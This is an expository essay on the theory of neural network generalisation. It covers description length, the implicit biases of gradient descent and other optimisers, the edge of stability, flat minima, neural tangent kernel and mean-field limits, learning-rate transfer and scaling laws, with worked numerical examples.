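If λ captured something like program length, it could be used as a test that doesn't require reading the weights. Researchers estimate a local version of λ by running Langevin dynamics close to the trained parameters and recording the average rise in loss. One-parameter cases show why this works. If a sampler draws w with density proportional to exp(−tw²), the average of tw² equals λ, which is 1/2. If the density is proportional to exp(−tw⁴), the average of tw⁴ also equals λ, which in this case is 1/4.

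*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) uses this coefficient to extend minimum description length to models with redundant parameters. In an ordinary model, stating d parameters precisely enough for n examples takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits. With a million parameters and a million examples, that is roughly 10 million bits. Locating a region with prior share n^(−λ) takes λ log₂ n bits, or about 200,000 bits if λ is 10,000. Urdshals proves that there is a code, describing first the model and then the data, whose extra length for large n depends on λ. The paper also relates estimates of λ to practical ways of compressing networks.

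This gives λ a clear meaning as a measure of how many bits it takes to state the weights to someone who already has the architecture. In one reply to Skalse, λ is similarly the number of bits needed to refine an almost correct setting per bit of improvement in the loss, so each halving of ε takes λ more bits. Kolmogorov complexity instead measures how many bits it takes to specify a function from scratch. Much of the information about which function to compute may be in the constant c, which λ doesn't include, and a function with a very short program may still need many precise weights. Compressible weights are therefore evidence that the function has a short description given the architecture, but showing that it has a short program takes a further argument.

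The geometry of the loss also changes during training. According to Carroll, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers acquire the ability to learn from examples in their input in distinct stages. Probing the loss around the current parameters revealed these stages without requiring advance knowledge of what the network was learning.

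### Finding programs by small steps

Those stages matter because the hypothesis still has to explain how gradient descent finds a good program. Known approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time, and an ordinary training run doesn't. Furman suggests, in what he calls speculation, that programs with shared parts lie near each other in parameter space, and that simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones. Training could then build a program piece by piece, and each piece would lower the loss enough to guide the next step.

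If that is right, what a network learns depends on what it has learned before, and training can miss even a solution with a large volume if nothing along the way reduces the loss. Such a search would favour programs whose unfinished versions are already useful, which some of the shortest programs lack. The standard example is parity, where the label indicates whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. Parity has a very short program, but partly correct versions of it barely reduce the loss. Furman accepts that the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning is substantial, at least in theory.

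## What preferences does gradient descent itself add?

A network's architecture and random starting weights already favour some functions over others. Gradient descent adds further preferences through the path it takes to a good fit. In linear regression, we can work out these preferences exactly.

### The smallest solution

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is

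(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2).

The first factor is a single number, so the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2). If the weights start at (0, 0), they keep the form (c, 2c). Fitting the label requires 5c = 5, so gradient descent ends at (1, 2).

The solution (1, 2) is also the shortest. Every other solution differs from it by a multiple of (2, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 2). By Pythagoras, the squared length of any solution is 5 plus the squared length of that difference, which gives 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). With more examples, each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so by the same argument gradient descent finds the shortest weight vector that fits them all.

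The loss contains no penalty on length, so this preference is an implicit bias. It depends on the starting point. If gradient descent starts at (4, 0), it ends at (4.2, 0.4), the solution nearest to that point.

The shortest solution also depends on how we measure the inputs. If we record the second input in units a tenth the size, the example becomes (1, 20), and gradient descent ends at about (0.012, 0.249). In the original units these weights are (0.012, 2.49), so the first input now has almost no effect on the output. The data and the available functions are the same, but the model makes different predictions. A preference for short weights helps only when the scales of the inputs suit the problem. For the same reason, benign overfitting needs the signal to lie in directions where the inputs vary a lot.

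### The widest margin

Classifiers are usually trained with a loss that never reaches zero. For two classes, the logistic loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m grows with the model's confidence in the correct class and is positive when its answer is right. If a linear classifier can separate the training classes, gradient descent can always lower this loss by making the weights larger, so they grow forever. Simon and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Soudry and others that the direction of the weights still converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

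This happens because an example's influence on the gradient is about e^(−m) once m is large. An example with m = 10 has about 22,000 times as much influence as one with m = 20. The examples nearest the boundary therefore determine almost all of each step, and the boundary turns away from them until moving further from one would bring it closer to another. This is very slow because m grows only as the logarithm of training time, so going from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10.

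Simon and colleagues also cite similar results for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms are an example. The margin in these networks is measured from the scores relative to the size of the parameters, so whether a function has a large margin depends on whether the architecture can produce it with small parameters.

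### Strong patterns first

Removing the nonlinear steps from a network leaves a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another. It can compute only linear functions, but its output depends on products of weights, so training is more complicated than in linear regression. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training dynamics for the case of two matrices in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

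They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The relationship between inputs and outputs then splits into independent components, each connecting one input pattern to one output pattern with some strength s. Let a and b be the weights that carry a component through the two layers, so that the network has learned an amount u = ab of it. If a and b start equal,

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

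where the unit of time is one over the learning rate. Progress is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. In a network with a single matrix, the equation is du/dt = s − u. The table shows how long each network takes to learn half of a component, when u starts at 0.001 with two matrices and at 0 with one.

| Strength of the component | Two matrices | One matrix |
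|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.69 |

The single matrix learns every component at the same relative speed. With two matrices, the network has learned almost all of the strongest component at time 1, but less than 1% of the component with strength 1.

These solutions require specially aligned starting weights, but Saxe and colleagues found that they closely approximate training from small random weights. They also trained a network with tanh units on 32 items whose 1,000 features followed a branching tree. The network learned the components in a similar way, though they warn that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

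Gradient descent learns strong components first, but a large enough network trained for long enough also learns the weak ones, including any that come from noise. The order affects the final function if training stops early, which would leave out the weakest components, or if several functions fit the data. Simon and colleagues report that smaller starting weights, greater depth, noisier batches and weight decay all strengthen the preference for a few strong components.

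### Does a norm explain the preference?

In matrix completion, a version of the matrix-recovery problem that Alexander and colleagues studied, the learner sees some entries of a matrix and must predict the rest. Many matrices fit the entries it sees. If the learner represents its answer as a product of matrices with no nonlinear function between them, it is a deep linear network. Gradient descent from small weights then tends to find a matrix of low rank, even when the product could have any rank.

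Gunasekar and others conjectured that gradient descent was minimising the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the strengths of its components). That would extend the result for linear regression to networks by replacing ordinary length with another measure of size. Arora and others conjectured that no norm could account for the behaviour. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the question with a matrix of four entries, of which the learner sees three:

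| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | w (unseen) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every matrix that fits has rank 2, because its determinant is w × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, but it is close to rank 1 when w is large. When w = 0, the singular values are 1 and 1. When w = 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.099, so changing the matrix by only 0.099 would reduce its rank to 1. Getting close to rank 1 therefore conflicts with keeping the matrix small, because the nuclear norm is smallest at w = 0 and every norm grows without limit as w does.

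Razin and Cohen prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps sends w to infinity with probability at least one half. Around half of random starts give a product with a positive determinant, and training can't change its sign. As the network fits the two ones and the zero, the determinant can stay positive only if w times the entry near zero is greater than about 1. When that entry has fallen to 0.01, w must exceed about 100.

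This rules out norms as a general explanation, although other researchers have proved that the nuclear norm is correct in some special cases. Razin and Cohen suggest that gradient descent minimises rank instead, and they found a similar preference in a type of nonlinear network. Their example also shows that low rank doesn't guarantee a sensible prediction, since the value the network predicts for the unseen entry grows forever.

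### The edge of stability

The results so far mostly describe training with very small steps. Real training uses larger steps, which add a preference about the curvature of the loss.

Suppose the loss along one direction is ½Sx², where S is its curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηS)x. If η is 0.01 and S is 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x changes sign but shrinks. If S is 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and x grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. The boundary is S = 2/η, here 200. For a network, stability depends on the most curved direction, whose curvature is called the sharpness.

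In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and others found that, contrary to expectation, successful training often doesn't stay below this boundary. When they used the whole dataset at each step, sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to that value, while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. They called this regime the edge of stability.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, an image network trained with η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction, and the swings grew until the loss rose. But then the sharpness suddenly fell below 200, the swings shrank, and the cycle began again.

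The loss ½vx², with parameters v and x, shows why the sharpness falls. Here v is the curvature in the x direction. The derivative of the loss with respect to v is ½x², so each step lowers v by ½ηx², whether x is positive or negative. The swings in x largely cancel over two steps, but the reductions in v add up. Because each reduction is proportional to x², swings ten times as large lower the curvature a hundred times as fast.

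The same thing happens in a network. If the weights are displaced by x along the most curved direction u, the gradient is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇L is the gradient without the displacement and ∇S is the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. The middle term produces the swings and the last term reduces the sharpness. Damian and others had worked out this mechanism, called self-stabilisation, in 2023. Standard analyses miss it because they approximate the loss by a quadratic, whose curvature never changes.

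### A smooth path with a curvature penalty

The individual swings are hard to predict, so Cohen and colleagues model the average path instead. When one direction is at the edge of stability, their central flow is

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. They choose the one value of σ² that keeps the sharpness from rising above 2/η.

For example, suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction (3, 4), and sharpness rises only with the second coordinate. The flow moves in the direction (3, 0), because the curvature penalty cancels the part that would increase the sharpness. The penalty reduces the rate at which the loss falls from 25η to 9η. The loss along the central flow never rises, even though the loss at the actual weights often does.

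The learning rate η therefore affects the speed of training and also limits training to the region where sharpness is at most 2/η. Doubling η from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers this limit from 200 to 100 and can lead to a different network.

Cohen and colleagues tested the flow on six architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, using small image and sorting tasks. The flow usually stayed close to the weights that gradient descent reached and predicted the size of the swings. It was less accurate with large learning rates, with ReLU units and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The derivation is informal, so the case for the flow depends on these experiments.

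The original work covered only training on the full dataset without momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives central flows for momentum and for Adam. It also relates them to rod flow, which follows the midpoint between consecutive weight settings and the distance between them. Both kinds of flow average out the fast jumps from side to side, but central flow also averages out the slower growth and shrinkage of those jumps.

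None of this explains why sharpness rises, except in simplified models such as deep linear networks. The central flow also treats the loss as a black box, so it can show that a larger learning rate penalises curvature more, but not how that affects the network's predictions.

### Do flat solutions generalise better?

Many researchers have argued that low curvature itself improves generalisation. The idea dates back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s, and one argument for it uses description length. A parameter can move by δ = √(2ε/S) before the loss rises by ε, where S is the curvature. Reducing the curvature by a factor of 100 makes this range ten times as wide, so specifying the parameter takes about 3.3 fewer bits, which tightens a description-length bound.

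Experiments also support the idea. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* cites comparisons of training methods, such as small versus large batches, in which the flatter solutions generalised better. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly, has improved accuracy on image classification.

However, Dinh and others pointed out in 2017 that two networks can compute the same function and have very different sharpness. According to *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025), this objection shows that common measures of flatness may mislead. For example, suppose a network with two weights computes w₂ × max(0, w₁x) and must output 1 when x = 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit and give the same output for every x. With the loss ½(output − 1)², the sharpness at a solution is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about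 100 for the second.

With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where sharpness is at most 20, so it could settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). In this case, the limit affects the weights but not the predictions.

The objection shows that sharpness doesn't depend on the function alone, but sharpness could still track generalisation among the networks people train. With very small steps, w₁² − w₂² stays constant in this example, as Saxe and colleagues showed for the linear case. Training from small weights therefore keeps the two weights nearly equal and never comes near (10, 0.1). *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) concludes that one has to define flatness carefully, and notes that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber already thought a solution should be equally flat for each parameter.

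Later tests give stronger reasons for doubt because they compare networks trained by ordinary methods. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper solutions, which could also be more accurate and better calibrated. In artificial classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes increased sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly. They conclude that the right amount of sharpness depends on the function the network has to learn. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* also cites experiments in which flatter networks generalised worse.

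Flatness can also change without a change in accuracy, because flatness depends on the model's confidence. With the logistic loss, the curvature with respect to the model's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to the right class. This is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Once a linear classifier separates its training data, making all its weights larger eventually makes the loss flatter without changing any predicted class.

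Theory doesn't support the general claim either. *Flat Minima and Generalization* studies smooth, bowl-shaped problems in which some solution has zero loss on all data. Even in these problems, flat solutions can generalise poorly, and so can the solutions SAM finds. The paper also cites earlier work in which flat solutions generalised poorly but SAM still generalised well, so SAM's successes may not be due to flatness.

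### Training without batch noise

Noise from small batches has also been a popular explanation for generalisation. Apart from any resemblance to Bayesian sampling, this noise penalises curvature in the same way as the swings at the edge of stability. Random displacements x average to zero but x² has a positive average, so the term ½x²∇S keeps pushing the weights towards flatter regions. Noise can do this even when the sharpness is well below 2/η.

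Simon and colleagues report that larger learning rates and smaller batches both strengthen this effect. Doubling the learning rate and the batch size together often leaves the path of SGD nearly unchanged if the network sees the same number of examples. For Adam, theory suggests increasing the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size instead.

It is less clear how much generalisation depends on the noise. Cohen and colleagues say that the best results usually require small enough batches. They also cite a 2022 paper by Geiping and others, "Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization". Both claims can be true if other techniques can replace what the noise contributes.

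In Mingard and colleagues' experiment with odd and even digits, larger batches more than doubled Adam's test error but left it below 3%. Those batches still had some noise, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with full-batch training, which has none.

Nobody has yet found a central flow for SGD. Cohen and colleagues aren't sure one exists, because random batches may send the weights along different paths with no common average path.

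### SGD, Adam and Muon

Changing the optimiser changes which solution training tends to reach. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients, which makes the steps more equal across parameters. Adam is difficult to analyse, so *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) replaces it with sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction.

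In the regression example, sign descent from zero keeps the two weights equal. If its steps shrink suitably, it ends at (5/3, 5/3), the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, instead of gradient descent's (1, 2). This solution also relies more evenly on the two inputs, with the second supplying 67% of the prediction rather than 80%.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and makes its components equally strong, so components with strengths 10 and 0.1 would both have strength 1. Applied exactly to Saxe and colleagues' two-layer network, this rule makes a and b grow at the same constant speed for every component. The amount learned grows as the square of time, so a component of strength 1 finishes in about a third of the time that a component of strength 10 takes. Learning strong patterns first is therefore a property of ordinary gradient descent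 on these networks, and another optimiser can reverse it.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the comparison to classification. Gradient descent favours a large margin relative to the total length of the parameter vector, while Adam favours a large margin relative to the largest parameter. Versions of Muon that use another method for some parameters favour a large margin relative to a mixture of size measures. The result for Adam requires a learning rate that shrinks over time and omits the small constant used in practice to prevent division by zero.

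The optimisers also respond differently to curvature. Cohen and colleagues studied RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and found that it too reaches an edge of stability, with curvature measured relative to each parameter's step size. The curvature penalty slows ordinary gradient descent but speeds up RMSProp. When they removed the penalty from their model of RMSProp, training moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly.

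The choice of optimiser can affect what a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD and Adam on data with misleading shortcuts, such as a background that usually, but not always, indicates which animal is in a photograph. It reports that SGD tends to rely on the simplest feature that fits the training data, while Adam learns a richer set. Adam performed better on all six benchmark datasets of this kind. This shows that a preference for simple functions can make predictions worse, but not that Adam is better in general, because the benchmarks were designed to penalise shortcuts.

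## Are finite networks approximations of infinite ones?

Besides Bayesian inference and the search for short programs, training might approximate the training of an infinitely large network. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Engineers often solve equations for fluid flow by dividing space and time into a grid, and a finer grid gives a smaller error. Under the hypothesis, a network's width and depth correspond to the fineness of the grid, and a real network is a coarse, noisy version of an infinite one. Its finite size usually makes predictions worse but saves data, memory and computation.

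The limit can be defined without reference to any particular finite network, just as the target of a Markov chain sampler can be defined without reference to the chain. We can then ask how quickly real networks approach it. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, treats each layer as a sample from a continuous population of units. Using a hundred times as many independent units typically reduces the sampling error to a tenth.

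Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say that refuting it would require showing that finite size brings a general benefit that can't be achieved any other way. We can't judge the hypothesis without knowing how an infinite network behaves, which depends on how its weights are scaled.

### A network that is linear in its parameters

Close to the starting parameters θ₀, a network is approximately

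f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in θ, though it can be a complicated function of x. As long as the approximation holds, training is linear regression with the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) as fixed features.

Take the loss ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and infinitely small steps. Each example pushes the parameters along its own gradient, in proportion to its error:

dθ/dt = −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

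The prediction at any input x therefore changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its value for two inputs is large when the same parameter changes affect the network's outputs at both, so correcting an error at one also changes the prediction at the other.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this picture becomes exact for fully connected networks as their hidden layers grow infinitely wide. The kernel then does not depend on the random draw of the weights and stays constant during training. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists other requirements, including special scaling factors and an infinitesimal learning rate.

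The kernel stays constant because of the scaling factors. Suppose the output is 1/√n times a weighted sum of n hidden units. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is then of order 1/√n, so gradient descent moves each weight by about 1/√n. Each move changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and n of them together change it by an amount of order 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by roughly 0.01, which barely alters any unit's response, but the output can still reach the label.

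### Some errors shrink faster than others

Let e be the list of training errors and K the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Then de/dt = −Ke, and the part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt). At t = 5, about 0.7% of the starting error remains along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, while 95% remains along one with eigenvalue 0.01.

For example, suppose two similar inputs each have a kernel value of 0.505 with themselves and 0.495 with each other. The eigenvalue is 1 for moving both predictions together and 0.01 for moving them apart. If the labels are 3 and 1 and both predictions start at 0, the predictions at t = 5 are about 2.04 and 1.94. The network has learned the average of the labels but hardly any of the difference between them, and it doesn't learn half of the difference until about t = 69.

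This tendency to learn patterns in the order of their eigenvalues is called spectral bias. Jacot and colleagues suggest it as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow modes. In Saxe and colleagues' two-matrix network, the order depended on how strongly each input pattern predicted an output. But in the NTK limit, the order depends only on the architecture and the inputs, so shuffling the labels leaves the kernel and all its modes unchanged.

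### Predicting test error from the kernel

If the outputs start at zero, training ends at a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

f(x) = Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with c = K⁻¹y,

which is ordinary kernel regression. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can accurately predict the average test error of such a model for any target function, given the structure of the inputs. The usual calculation uses the kernel's eigenvalues λᵢ over the whole source of inputs. It assumes that training learns a fraction

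Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

of each mode, and chooses κ so that the fractions add up to n, the number of examples. For labels without noise, the expected squared error is then approximately

[n / (n − Σ Lᵢ²)] × Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ²,

where vᵢ is the amount of mode i in the target.

Suppose a kernel has 10 major modes with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 minor modes with eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 100 training examples. Then κ is about 0.01, so training learns about 99% of each major mode and 9% of each minor one (10 × 0.99 + 1,000 × 0.09 ≈ 100). The error is about 0.0001 if the target is a single major mode of size 1, and about 1 if it is a single minor mode of the same size, which is no better than always predicting zero.

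Wolpert expressed the fit between a learner and the world as an inner product, and in this limit we can calculate that fit. A fixed kernel generalises well when the target lies mostly in modes with large eigenvalues. This explains why networks in this limit generalise, provided we can also explain why real targets lie mostly in those modes.

### Where a fixed kernel fails

The fractions also show what the kernel can't learn. Suppose each input is a list of 100 random values of +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. The infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network treats all 100 positions alike, so each of the 161,700 products of three has the same eigenvalue. Training therefore learns the same fraction of each, and the fractions can't add up to more than n, the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, the kernel learns at most about 6% of the right product.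 A learner that could work out which three positions matter would need far less data, but it would have to change its features. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) points out that a kernel that doesn't evolve can't do this.

Ordinary networks can do this if the target function includes a simple term they can learn first. In a staircase function such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, learning to use x₁ from the first term makes x₁x₂ easier to find, which in turn makes x₁x₂x₃ easier to find. A product of three inputs on its own has no simpler term to learn first.

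Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared trained networks with their own NTKs. On staircase functions, and on functions that depend on only a few directions in the input, the networks began to outperform their kernels after about 1,000 examples and eventually had errors orders of magnitude smaller. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the kernel of a wide ResNet performed about as well as the network until about 10,000 examples. So how well the fixed kernel approximates the network depends heavily on the task. The best modern architectures usually outperform their kernels, and *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) cites earlier evidence that they do so consistently and by substantial margins.

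### Wide networks that learn features

Infinite width doesn't rule out feature learning. If we replace the factor 1/√n in the earlier example with 1/n and raise the learning rate in proportion to n, each weight can move by an amount of order 1 however wide the network is. The n resulting changes of size 1/n add up to a change of order 1 in the output. Theorists call this a mean-field limit because they follow the distribution of all the units rather than individual units. They call training lazy when the features barely change and rich when the features adapt to the data.

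The scale of the output has the same effect in a finite network. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and others, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved, because tiny changes were enough to fit the data.

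The Discretization Hypothesis therefore has a problem similar to Solomonoff induction's dependence on the choice of programming language. The same 200-unit network belongs to one sequence of ever wider networks that becomes lazy and to another that stays rich, so we must choose a scaling rule before we can say which infinite network it approximates.

Taking depth to infinity also requires choosing how to scale each layer's contribution. In a residual network (ResNet), the activations can blow up unless each layer contributes less as the number of layers L grows. In the limit, the activations change smoothly from layer to layer if the contributions shrink as 1/L, and wander randomly if they shrink as 1/√L. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under these two rules, and say it isn't clear which limit matters more.

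Early mean-field theory also dealt mainly with networks with one hidden layer. In *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, Golikov (2020) found that a mean-field limit approximated finite networks better than the NTK unless learning rates were very small. But gradient descent had no non-trivial mean-field limit in networks with more than two hidden layers. He concluded that both theories had considerable limitations.

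### Learning rates that carry over to larger models

The maximal update parameterisation (μP), which Yang and Hu published in 2021, extended the rich limit to networks of any depth. It writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

and chooses the exponent c for each type of layer so that features keep changing during training, without vanishing or exploding, as the width grows.

With Adam, for example, each step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, η. A hidden unit with n inputs adds up n such changes, which tend to reinforce one another, so its value changes by about ηn. If the width rises from 100 to 10,000, the learning rate for hidden layers must fall by a factor of 100 to keep that change the same.

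Once the formula includes this factor, engineers can tune η₀ on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues show this for transformers trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider with the standard parameterisation, but stayed nearly constant with μP. A company that can afford only one full-size training run can therefore choose its learning rate in advance.

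Transferring settings such as the learning rate from small models to large ones is the clearest practical success of the theory of infinite networks, and it supports the idea that both approximate a common limit. The support is indirect because the theory is asymptotic, and the widths of real models are much smaller than the number of training examples. Transfer therefore works only if the best settings stabilise at modest widths. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly, but the limit theorem alone doesn't guarantee this. A good learning rate also doesn't explain why the trained model predicts well on new data.

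### How far real networks are from the limit

The lazy theory applies only when a network's width is large compared with its depth. According to *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026), corrections for finite width become important in fully connected networks when the number of layers is proportional to the width. Recurrent networks apply the same weights repeatedly, so errors accumulate sooner, after a number of steps proportional to the square root of the width. If we ignore constants, a width of 10,000 corresponds to 10,000 layers in a fully connected network but only 100 steps in a recurrent one. *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (2021) explains that when depth and width go to infinity together, the NTK stays random and changes from the start of training.

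Taking the limits in a different order can also give a different answer. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves that the order doesn't matter for a simple class of residual networks without nonlinear steps. For other networks, the result can depend on a ratio, such as data to width. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that when the amount of data grows in proportion to the width, the errors of Bayesian networks can differ strongly from the lazy prediction. For fully connected networks, the correction is mostly a single factor that multiplies the kernel. For convolutional networks, it has more structure and can also change the average prediction. The paper argues that the ratio of examples to width may classify networks better than the division into lazy and rich.

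*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) starts from the lazy limit but calls it a poor model of deep networks, because real ones learn representations. It recovers this learning through corrections that shrink as the width grows, so in its account feature learning is a benefit of finite size. This is not the refutation that Simon and colleagues describe, because a rich infinite network learns features too.

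The same reply works for the learning rate, because Cohen and colleagues' central flow takes infinitely small steps but still reproduces the curvature penalty of large ones. The words "any other way" make the hypothesis very hard to refute. A claim about one specific limit, with a bound on how far a network of a given width can be from it, would be much easier to test.

### Does more feature learning mean better features?

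Feature learning may explain why networks beat fixed kernels, but Göring and colleagues argue that trying to predict generalisation from how much the features change confuses the strength of feature learning with the quality of the features. They define quality as the NTK's test error minus the trained network's test error. For strength, they examine several existing measures, including how much the NTK differs before and after training.

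They then trained networks on true and on shuffled labels, which a measure of useful features should distinguish. The change in the kernel failed to distinguish them for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but succeeded for a staircase function with about 3,000 or more training examples. Even there, the difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, although this barely affected generalisation.

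Measures based on hidden units were similarly unreliable. With 20,000 examples of a staircase function, the network trained on shuffled labels had a last layer with the few dedicated features one would expect from successful feature learning, while the network trained on true labels did not. Yet the test loss was 6.4 for the network trained on shuffled labels and 0.0000002 for the one trained on true labels.

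These small experiments show that a network can reorganise its features thoroughly in order to memorise. They don't show that features are irrelevant to generalisation, and Göring and colleagues attribute the networks' lead on staircase functions to better features. Their measure of quality avoids the problem of memorisation by using the test error, so it can't explain the test error.

### A theory that lets the kernel change

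In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) keep the NTK but recompute it throughout training. The equation for df/dt still holds at each moment with the current kernel, so they add up the kernel's effects along the training path.

Litman and Guo divide possible patterns of training error into two groups. The signal channel contains the patterns that training reduces, and the reservoir contains those that never change the parameters. Suppose the same photograph appears twice in the training set, labelled 3 once and 1 the other time. The network must give both copies the same output. When that output is 2, the two errors are equal and opposite, so their effects on the parameters cancel. The errors remain in the training loss but can't affect any prediction on new data. Litman and Guo prove that the same is true of every reservoir pattern, however much the kernel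 changes.

The reservoir, which they use to explain benign overfitting, can't be the whole explanation when the fit is exact. Training never changes the outputs along a reservoir pattern, so a network that matches every noisy label after training must have learned the noise through the signal channel.

Inside the signal channel, Litman and Guo rely on the difference between consistent and random pushes. If every step moves a prediction by one unit in the same direction, 10,000 steps move it by 10,000 units. If the directions are random, they move it by only about 100. For label noise, they bound the effect on test predictions by a quantity of order

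T/√n + √(ηT/b),

where T is training time, n the number of examples and b the batch size. A real signal contributes an amount proportional to T. The term T/√n is there because the same noisy labels return on every pass through the data, so it also grows with training time and is smaller than the signal only by a factor of √n. The bound requires that replacing a couple of examples would hardly change the relevant gradients, which nobody has established for ordinary large networks.

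Another theorem gives, for squared loss, a matrix that converts the change in the training outputs exactly into the change in the test outputs. Litman and Guo tested it on a network whose kernel moved by up to 4.8 times its original size, so training was far from lazy. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991, but the relative error was 16.5%, which is large for a result described as exact. The matrix is computed from gradients recorded during the run, including those at the test inputs, so it describes a finished run and can't forecast a new one. Different labels would have produced a different training path and a different matrix.

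The theory does suggest a change to the optimiser. Adam should update a parameter only when

μ² > σ²/(b − 1),

where μ is the average of that parameter's gradient over the batch and σ² is its variance across examples. With 101 examples and a standard deviation of 1, the average must exceed 0.1 in size. On division modulo 97, a task where networks grok, a small transformer reached 95% accuracy on new pairs after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for the usual version of Adam. The rule also raised the accuracy of a language model with half a billion parameters from 56.6% to 64.1% when 30% of the preferences it learned from had been swapped.

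These gains are promising but come from small tests. They also give limited support to the rest of the theory, because ignoring gradients that are inconsistent across examples is a sensible precaution under almost any explanation of overfitting.

### Scaling laws

Any theory of large networks should explain how their loss depends on size. Within a family of architectures, test loss falls predictably with the amount of data, the number of parameters and the amount of computation. For P tokens of training data, the law is roughly

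loss = L∞ + c P^(−α),

where L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Companies use such curves to plan training runs, but they find the exponent α by fitting it to smaller runs.

Kernel theory explains how a power law could arise. Suppose the target's squared coefficient on mode i falls as i^(−b). Under suitable conditions on the eigenvalues, a kernel method learns roughly the first n modes from n examples, and the remaining modes leave an error of about n^(−(b−1)). If b is 1.5, four times as much data halves the error. The exponent depends on how the target lines up with the kernel's modes.

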